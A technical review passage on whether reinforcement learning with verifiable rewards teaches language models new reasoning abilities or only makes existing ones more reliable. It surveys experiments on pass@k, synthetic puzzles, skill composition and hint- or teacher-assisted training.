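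Later results on harder problems are less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain on MATH-500 across three models. Its ordinary samples already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, which left less to recover. This probably explains only part of the difference from Karan and Du's results, where power sampling still recovers 61% of the gain when the low-temperature score is the baseline.

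On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. It also raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the lack of improvement could be partly due to the sampler failing on long answers. Even a perfect sampler would favour the model's most likely answers, whereas RLVR reinforces answers that the verifier accepts. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, power sampling makes that mistake more common. The AIME result is therefore evidence against this form of sharpening, but it does not show that RLVR created a new ability.

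Zhang and colleagues also tested which token choices produce the gain. They let the starting model write each answer but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was alone enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%. The gain seems to depend on where a token appears as well as which token it is.

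With 256 attempts, the starting model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, while a combination of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices can therefore be more useful than its coverage suggests. However, the combination's lead over the starting model could be due to chance, and running both models together takes more compute per attempt.

### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

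Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the correct answer was a guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task whose test set has only 30 possible answers. The starting model solved every problem in that set within 8,192 attempts, but uniform guessing among 30 answers would solve any given problem within 128 attempts 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve about 12% of problems within 128 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Guessing does not fully explain the crossing, however, because Yue and colleagues also found it on programming problems with unit tests.

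Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each answer's reasoning several times, and compared the results when at least one, most or all of the judgements had to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

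Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. Under the stricter metric, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model also soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

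This is strong evidence that lucky answers can distort comparisons at large k, but it comes from one pair of models and depends on an imperfect judge. The judge learned from long, detailed reasoning and might reject a short but valid argument as incomplete, which would put the starting model at a disadvantage. When Yue and colleagues checked rare successes by hand, they found sound reasoning more often than this result might suggest, but they checked far fewer problems.

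Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, sound attempts get a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative one. For example, if sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 10% of the time, and a fifth of attempts are sound, the average advantages in a large group are about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. The argument requires a mixed group. It is compatible with sharpening because the model must already produce some sound reasoning.

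### Why one attempt matters

Sharpening alone can turn an unusable model into a useful one. Wu and colleagues tested models on puzzles that require colouring a graph with 20 vertices so that no two connected vertices share a colour. ProRL's starting model solved almost none of these puzzles on the first attempt, but it solved 29% within 256 attempts and 90% within 4,096. After ProRL training, the model solved 88% on the first attempt. Training seems to have added little if the model is allowed 4,096 attempts, but few users would sample thousands of answers to get one solution.

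A program can check a graph colouring quickly and reliably. Medical questions and legal arguments usually have no such checker, so for those tasks pass@1 measures what the user gets.

Reliability also compounds in tasks with many steps. If a task takes 20 independent steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 80% of steps right completes the task about 1% of the time, while one that gets 95% right completes it about 36% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore turn a task the model rarely solves into one it often solves. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for ProRL's gains on graph colouring and similar puzzles.

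## When has training produced abilities the starting model lacked?

New abilities are hard to detect on ordinary benchmarks, so researchers have turned to invented tasks, where they can establish what the model could do before training.

### An invented puzzle language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory can remove tape from the front of the sequence and route the robot by the colour removed, or add tape to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining.

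In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its average pass rate was below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. Plain GRPO, with reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress on the 742 training problems.

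The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Failed programs could now earn different rewards, which gave GRPO a gradient. This partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

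Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress, and describe it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. The reward curve alone can't establish when that discovery happened. Each step sampled 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.1% would already produce a correct program in most steps. As with other hard prompts, the model may also have been improving steadily while successes were too rare for the improvement to show. Partial credit may have helped mainly by making successes common enough for ordinary GRPO to reinforce.

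This is a clear but narrow case of training extending a model's abilities, as measured with a budget of 128 attempts. The test problems came from the same template as the training problems, so the model may have learned a single procedure. The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

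Without partial credit, the model could still master the target family if it first trained on puzzles about matching repeated patterns. Training first on puzzles of similar difficulty about reading the tape as a binary number did not prepare it to do so.

### Longer training

ProRL tested whether much longer training on a wide range of tasks would give a model new abilities. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It periodically replaced the reference copy used in the KL penalty with a more recent one, so that the penalty would not keep pulling the model back to its starting point.

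Results on some logic puzzles support the view that training added new abilities, but the conclusion depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model could not solve many of their graph-colouring puzzles in 256 attempts, while the trained model solved most of those on its first attempt. With 4,096 attempts, the same result looks like sharpening, in which training makes a model more reliable at puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

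ProRL's mixed training set also makes it hard to tell which part of the training produced the gains. Later experiments address this by using much narrower tasks, and some control what the model learns in pretraining.

### The edge of competence

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes experiments on models with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Problems with more operations were harder. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every reasoning step was also correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

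The researchers then used GRPO to train four versions of the model separately, on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, all four versions improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128, so training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15–20 operations, which that version had not trained on. The gains reached 42% when the training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

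The researchers call this productive range the edge of competence. It consists of problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. They argue that it reconciles the two sides of the debate. Yue and colleagues found no gain in coverage on mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers heavily, while the positive results come mostly from unfamiliar tasks. The researchers recommend training on problems that the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k, and selecting new problems as the model improves.

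A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining problems had up to 20 operations in the familiar setting but only two in the new one. GRPO then trained the model on problems of every length in both settings. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the longer reasoning did not transfer to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

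One per cent of a 10-billion-token training set is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice with simple problems. The experiment doesn't establish whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters, so the 1% figure may not apply to larger models. Its results suggest that RLVR can teach a model to combine simple operations into long solutions if the model has already learned those operations in the relevant setting.

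The researchers also tried rewarding correct reasoning steps. Basing 20% of the reward on the final answer and 80% on the steps worked well, as did rewarding an answer only if every step was correct. On problems with 15–20 operations, rewarding the steps raised pass@1 by 4–5% compared with rewarding the answer alone. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the evaluation also required correct steps. In ordinary mathematics, a program usually can't check each step this reliably.

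More preparation before RLVR helped too. Spending part of a fixed compute budget on further next-token training with problems of 11–14 operations, then the rest on GRPO, beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. RLVR may therefore be poor at teaching basic skills even when it is good at extending them.

### How better steps can make new problems solvable

The debate depends partly on whether "ability" refers to individual steps or whole problems. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model more reliable at individual steps can let it solve more problems, because the success rates of independent steps multiply. Raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% increases the pass rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 16.8%.

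A model with a pass rate of 0.24% would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, and an evaluator would then probably conclude that it lacked the ability and only gained it later. With 1,024 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The extra attempts make little difference on longer problems. A 20-step problem has a pass rate of about 1 in 29 billion if the model gets each step right 30% of the time, and 12% if it gets each step right 90% of the time. Training could produce this increase just by making the model more reliable at the kinds of steps it can already do.

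Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented algebra systems, including one based on knitting instructions and another on rotor settings in a simplified Enigma machine. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with one operation, then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models had failed 128 times, 22.6% reached a pass rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average pass rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

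The product of the success rates on the individual steps also correlated strongly with success on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports the account, though correlation doesn't establish that the steps are independent. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost little.

### New ways to take a step

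Getting better at known steps can't explain every positive result, because models sometimes learn steps that nobody showed them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During RLVR, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. The hard problems were those whose step-by-step solution would not fit within that limit.

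The starting model solved none of the 16 problems in each of the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a". The researchers could check every replacement against the rules, so they know that these shortcuts were valid and absent from the pretraining data.

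The shortcuts developed slowly. Early in training, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single ones at around 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

Models learned the shortcuts only if their pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. When the data contained as many reductions but fewer consecutive ones, training did not produce the same shortcuts. Models seem to have needed practice with sequences of steps before they could learn to compress them.

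Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits one gate at a time and tested it on circuits that needed shortcuts to fit within the token limit. The starting model rarely solved these circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing difficulty levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also correctly used, on seven of nine circuits, a shortcut that training had never required, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of replacements.

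The starting models might have solved many of these problems step by step with a higher token limit, so the experiments are better evidence that RLVR can create new procedures than that it can teach models to solve problems they inherently could not solve before. Even so, creating a new procedure goes beyond making answers the model could already produce more likely.

### Can training teach a model to combine skills?

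Many hard problems require combining familiar skills in new ways. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or sorting letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", and later prompts left out their definitions, so the model had to remember what each one did.

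The researchers then used RLVR to train the model on either single functions or pairs in which one function's output is the other's input. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage. After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. It solved fewer than 25% with two and almost none with three, so getting better at single functions was not enough to teach it to combine them.

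Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy on combinations of three to about 30% and on combinations of four to about 15%, although the model had never trained on combinations that long. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. If training had only made the starting model's existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

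Training on pairs also changed the model's mistakes on three-function problems. Before training, more than half of its answers ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function incorrectly. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers, never got above 2.6% on three-function problems, even with the same kind of pairs.

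The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, without any RLVR on Countdown. The skill carried over only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic skills.

### The case against

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a different conclusion with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of digits. The model first learned to solve individual problems from worked examples. GRPO then trained it on chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next.

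GRPO greatly improved performance on the longer chains if the worked examples included chains of two problems. Without any such examples, GRPO didn't improve performance, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RLVR can extend the ability to combine skills but can't create it, and acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

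Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, which were probably closer to the limit of what their model could do than chains of three to five. Their model was also larger. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that it might already have learned to combine functions in pretraining, which would make its starting point closer to that of the model that had seen chains of two.

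The rewards also differed in how reliably they indicated a correct solution. With 11 possible answers, a random guess is right about 9% of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains at least one success 53% of the time. GRPO can therefore produce updates throughout training even if the successes carry almost no information about how to combine the problems. The exact output of several string functions is much harder to guess, so a reward in Yuan and colleagues' task is far stronger evidence that the model combined the functions correctly.

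*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used similar string functions but first fine-tuned the model on chains of three functions. It then compared 300 steps of RLVR on single functions with 300 steps on chains. Training on single functions raised accuracy on new chains of four from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on chains raised it to 42.6%. Practising single functions therefore did help a model that could already combine them, though much less than practising combinations.

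The results fit together better when arranged by what the model had learned before RLVR:

| Experiment | Learned before RLVR | RLVR problems | Result on harder combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Near zero with three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs | About 30% with three functions |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Individual problems | Chains of 3–5 | No improvement |
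| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Individual problems and chains of 2 | Chains of 3–5 | Large improvement |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of 3 | Single functions | From 4.8% to 14.8% with four functions |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of 3 | Chains of 3 | From 4.8% to 42.6% with four functions |

More evidence for training on combinations comes from *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions barely helped three different models carry out mixed sequences of them, while training on the sequences improved both the sequences and the single operations. In the hardest task, the model had to work through several branches and then merge the results. It was already nearly perfect at the individual operations, so they had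 little room to improve, and after training on them it still failed almost completely on large problems.

Wang and colleagues did get large gains from training on single operations, perhaps because their models could already work through a chain of operations and mainly needed to do each step more accurately. This would also explain why training on single functions helped Kong and colleagues' model but did almost nothing for Yuan and colleagues' model on longer combinations.

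*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to existing problems by using the answer to one problem as an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average scores per attempt, and the models already solved many of the chains after training on the original problems, so training on pairs may just have made them more reliable on chains they could already sometimes solve.

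The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown. The model learned expressions that split the work evenly between two parts before it learned deep, lopsided ones. It also learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and puzzles that required unfamiliar solution structures, but some lopsided structures remained difficult throughout.

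### Problems that need a different strategy

Training has been much less successful when a problem needs a new kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark that preceded DELTA, tests whether models can find new strategies separately from whether they can combine skills. RLVR greatly improved accuracy on the individual skills it trained, often to more than 69%. The models rarely combined those skills successfully, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models failed to combine skills because no training problems rewarded doing so, but this would not explain why they failed to find new strategies.

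In DELTA, Sun and colleagues found a similar result in programming. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using simple versions of six kinds of problem. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these kinds in new ways, compared with almost none before. They think combining is easier in programming because a model can often merge the code for two simulations without inventing a new method. But success stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

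Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide a more controlled example. Their arithmetic problems either give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, or give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forwards is easiest on the first kind, and working backwards is easiest on the second. They fine-tuned separate models on worked examples of one or both strategies, then trained each model with GRPO on longer problems of both kinds.

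| Strategies in the worked examples | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both strategies quickly learned when to use each. The forward-only model scored 10.7% on problems that suit backward reasoning before GRPO and 11.0% afterwards, barely better than guessing among 11 answers. It kept receiving rewards but never learned the missing strategy. The backward-only model improved at the strategy it already had, going from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit backward reasoning.

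The boundary between a new combination and a new strategy is blurry. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned valid shortcuts absent from its pretraining, but it built them by compressing sequences of familiar rules. The failures involve methods the model could not easily assemble from what it already did.

### What predicts extension?

A low starting pass rate leaves room for training to add new abilities but does not make that likely. When training did add them, the model usually already had most of the necessary skills, and training gave it a way to make progress with them, such as problems at the edge of its competence, partial credit that distinguished better failed attempts from worse ones, or more reliable steps. If the model did not yet know how to combine its skills, the training problems also had to require combining them.

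Sharpening is more likely when pretraining already covers the task well and the starting model can solve most of the test problems given enough attempts. RLVR can then raise pass@1 a lot, but pass@k has little room to rise. If the model lacks a basic skill or the right kind of strategy, training may improve neither score, even when lucky guesses keep producing rewards.

These conditions explain most of the results, but researchers identified them mostly after seeing those results. The evidence also comes mainly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and from tasks with clearly separated skills. In ordinary mathematics, it is hard to list the skills a problem needs or to check which of them a model learned in pretraining. A stronger test would be to predict, before training, which unsolved problems a model will learn to solve.

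### Do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 settle the question?

AI systems can now solve problems far harder than those in these experiments. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, The Decoder, May 2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

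Nobody had found these results before, so the models could not have copied them from their training data. This shows that AI systems can do more than repeat known solutions. But Yue and colleagues' claim is about what RLVR adds to a starting model, which can also produce answers that appear nowhere in its training data.

Other factors could have contributed to the discoveries. Larger models and better pretraining may have supplied the necessary knowledge. A system can also make many attempts and discard the failures with a proof checker, so even a low pass rate can produce a usable result. People may contribute too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

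Blind search is an unlikely explanation for some results. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The model must have narrowed the search, but it could have learned to do this in pretraining, in RLVR or in both.

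Long proofs are especially hard to interpret because small improvements in reliability compound over many steps. RLVR could have been essential to a discovery even if it only made familiar steps more reliable. It could also have taught the model new ways to reason, and we could not tell which from the finished proof.

To credit RLVR with one of these discoveries, a laboratory would have to give the same problem to the model as it was before RLVR, with the same tools, human guidance and computing budget. That earlier model must also never have seen the published proof. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for any of these discoveries, so they don't yet show whether RLVR extended the models' abilities.

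## What help turns an unsolved prompt into a usable lesson?

Training on other prompts does not always teach a model to solve a problem it currently fails. Many researchers therefore give the model extra information during training, such as part of a known solution, help from a stronger model, or worked examples of other problems. In most of these methods, the extra information lets some rollouts succeed, so GRPO can learn from a group that contains both successes and failures. Users will not supply the same help after training, so the model's performance on the plain prompt is what matters.

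### Starting partway through a solution

A solution prefix is the opening part of a correct solution. The trainer puts it at the start of the model's answer, and the model writes the rest. A longer prefix usually makes the problem easier, so the trainer can use its length to control difficulty. The right length changes as the model improves, and Beliaev therefore keeps adjusting it in a method called AdaPrefix-GRPO:

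1. Before training, sample the model on 512 problems with prefixes of several lengths, and choose the length at which it succeeds about half the time.
2. Make the prefix a little longer for problems that looked hard at the start and a little shorter for easy ones.
3. Every ten updates, compare the recent success rate with 50%, and lengthen or shorten all the prefixes accordingly.
4. Over the last fifth of training, lower the maximum length to zero, so that the model finishes by solving whole problems.

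The target success rate p is 50% because the factor p(1 − p) in the average update is largest there. The trainer computes no gradient for the prefix, so the model learns only from text it wrote.

The model kept its gain without the prefixes. On 1,000 new hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 22.8% on the first attempt before training, 30.1% after GRPO and 48.2% after AdaPrefix-GRPO, with equal compute for the two training runs. Keeping prefix lengths fixed throughout training gave only 36.2%. Skipping the gradual removal in step 4 still gave 44.8%, so most of what the model learned by finishing solutions carried over to writing them from the beginning. Pass@16 was also higher with AdaPrefix-GRPO, at 56.3% compared with 35.1% for GRPO.

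Beliaev also tested the trained model on problems that the starting model had failed 16 times out of 16. It solved about 17% of them on a single attempt and 22% within 16 attempts, so it succeeded on roughly three quarters of its attempts at the problems it solved at least once. It is unclear how many of these problems the model learned because of the prefixes, since Beliaev gives no matching figure for plain GRPO and 16 failures are compatible with a starting pass rate of up to 17%.

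The method requires a full solution to every training problem, whereas ordinary RLVR requires only the final answer. The solutions in this experiment came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so giving a model part of a known solution can amount to giving it help from a stronger teacher.

### Training with a hint, testing without one

A model that gets better at using hints may not get better at solving problems without them. For example, it could learn to finish a half-written solution but still be unable to start one. *Off-Context GRPO*, by Agrawal and colleagues, tries to correct for this mismatch.

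The researchers collected 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times out of 64. For each one, they added the first 20% of the reference solution to the prompt, then lengthened this hint in steps of 20% until at least one of eight rollouts succeeded. They trained on both the original and the hinted prompts. For each token in a hinted rollout, they multiplied the advantage by

probability of the token without the hint / probability of the token with the hint

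A step keeps its full weight if the model would have taken it without the hint, and gets less weight if it was likely only because of the hint. Longer hints make these weights noisier, which is a reason to use the shortest hint that works.

Suppose a hint raises the pass rate from p to q. If the trainer applied the ratio to whole answers, successes would have an average weight of p/q and failures (1 − p)/(1 − q). With a p of 1% and a q of 50%, these are 0.02 and 1.98. The average update is then

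p(1 − q)g₊ − (1 − p)q·g₋

where g₊ and g₋ are again the average log-probability gradients over correct and incorrect rollouts on the plain prompt. Because p·g₊ + (1 − p)g₋ = 0, this simplifies to p·g₊, which is ∇p, the same average update as training without hints. An exact correction would therefore not make the model learn a hard problem any faster on average. It could only make the updates less noisy, by replacing rare successes that count fully with frequent successes that count for little.

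The actual algorithm applies the ratio to each token separately. Most tokens in a success reached with a hint have a ratio close to 1 and keep most of their weight, so the correction is only partial. The results below are accuracies on a single attempt without hints. The uncorrected version is a reimplementation of Qu and colleagues' *POPE*, which also uses the shortest hint that produces a success.

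| Model size | Training | Hard training problems | Average on three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 0.7% | 26.8% |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| 7 billion | Hints, uncorrected | 6.8% | 30.3% |
| 7 billion | Hints, corrected | 6.2% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 billion | Hints, uncorrected | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| 3 billion | Hints, corrected | 1.3% | 25.2% |

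The 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve far more of the training problems with uncorrected hints, but did slightly better on the test sets with corrected ones. This fits the algebra, since the correction removes much of the extra push towards solutions that depend on the hint. This comparison uses one run per method, so a difference of about one point on the test sets could be chance. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model average three runs.

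The 7-billion-parameter model kept its gains without hints, but they were modest. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 14.8% of the 595 problems, compared with 7.0% after GRPO. The starting model solved 4.7% with 16 new attempts per problem, although it had failed all 64 earlier attempts at each one.

### Learning from a stronger model

If no written solution exists, a stronger model may be able to provide one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a teacher only for problems near the limit of what the model can solve. Each round of their method has three steps:

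1. Sample the model up to 256 times on every training problem and record when it first succeeds.
2. Choose some problems that took more than 32 attempts and some that stayed unsolved after 256. Have the teacher write a solution to each, including a check halfway through and a second approach, and fine-tune the model on these solutions.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes hard problems but still gives enough mixed groups.

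The researchers repeated this for three rounds. The method specifies 20 teacher solutions per round, but the actual runs used between 20 and 43. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The models had no teacher at test time, so the gain does not depend on continued help.

The size of the gain is less certain. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, are so small that one more solved problem raises a score by 3.3 points. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO beat the teacher-guided method on two of the three benchmarks. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while Beliaev measured 57.8% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The prompt format or a length limit may have greatly lowered the larger model's score. If so, part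 of the improvement could come from learning to answer in the expected way.

A teacher can also help without the student imitating it. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu et al., 2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter teacher to help a smaller student model. For each question that the student fails more than half the time, the method adds one correct answer from the teacher and one wrong answer from the student to the prompt, in random order. The student is told that one is correct and one is wrong, but not which. It then writes its own solution, which GRPO scores as usual. A second kind of prompt lists the student's wrong answers and labels them all as wrong.

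The researchers trained the models on questions about images and also tested them on text-only benchmarks. The smallest student, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 25.2% on the text-only benchmarks before training. Distillation from the same teacher lowered this to about 23%, while GRPO raised it to 28.7% and the new method raised it to 33.1%, all on plain prompts. A small model that copies a much larger one on a narrow set of questions can lose general ability, and keeping the teacher's text out of the update seems to avoid this.

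Neither method needs a person to write solutions in advance, but the teacher has to be able to solve the problems.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. *I-SDPO*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses self-distillation only when every rollout in a group fails.

The copy receives the problem, the correct solution and the student's failed attempt. At each position in that attempt, it computes the probability of every possible next token. The student, which receives only the problem and its own attempt so far, then learns to match those probabilities. This gives it feedback on every token even though all the rewards are zero.

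The copy is an imperfect guide because it has to continue from the student's mistakes, may be biased towards the style of the solution it was given, and shares most of the student's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of imitating an imperfect guide in a simple model where the reward loss and the imitation loss are both quadratic with the same curvature. If imitation has weight λ relative to the reward, training settles a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way from the best point for the reward to the best point for imitation, which is halfway when the weights are equal.

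I-SDPO avoids most of this because it returns to GRPO as soon as one rollout succeeds. With 16 rollouts per group, it uses the copy in 18.5% of groups for a prompt with a 10% pass rate, but in only 0.3% for a prompt with a 30% pass rate. It therefore uses the copy less often as the model improves, at a different speed for each prompt.

On four sets of science questions, the method averaged 70.31% accuracy, compared with 56.67% for GRPO. The model saw no solutions at test time, so it had learned something it could use without them. But these are single-attempt scores, so the gain could still be sharpening. The method also needs a known solution for each training problem, unlike NAPO.

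### Examples from other problems

A model can sometimes learn from a problem it can't yet solve if it sees solutions to other problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) keep a small collection of solved problems and add two of them to some of the training prompts. The share of prompts with examples starts at half and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. Some prompts have no examples even at the start, so the model can't rely on them completely.

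The method worked best on Q, a programming language for financial databases that differs greatly from common ones. The starting model had some pretraining on Q but solved none of the test problems, and adding examples to its prompts without further training raised its score to only 0.4%. After plain GRPO, the model wrote valid Q code 89.1% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. After GRPO with examples in the training prompts, it solved 26.3% without examples in the test prompts. The examples came from a collection of only 50 solved programs. Both training runs gave partial credit for each unit test passed.

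Examples can also reduce accuracy. With RLOO instead of GRPO in training, they lowered accuracy on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%, although they raised it on a word-sorting task from 20.3% to 67.3%.

### Building practice problems from a hard one

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use hard problems as a source of new practice problems. They first tested whether a simpler related problem could help, using 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed in every rollout. They added an easier subproblem and its worked solution to each prompt, after checking that the solution did not reveal the answer to the original problem. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%.

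This help was only in the prompt. To turn it into training data, the researchers had stronger models solve each hard problem and break it into up to three easier ones, then break those down further. They kept a set of subproblems only if seeing their solutions helped some model solve the larger problem. The stronger models then wrote harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combined them step by step into new full-sized problems with a structure like the original's. The researchers kept a new problem if gpt-oss-120b solved it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct answer fit within the length limit.

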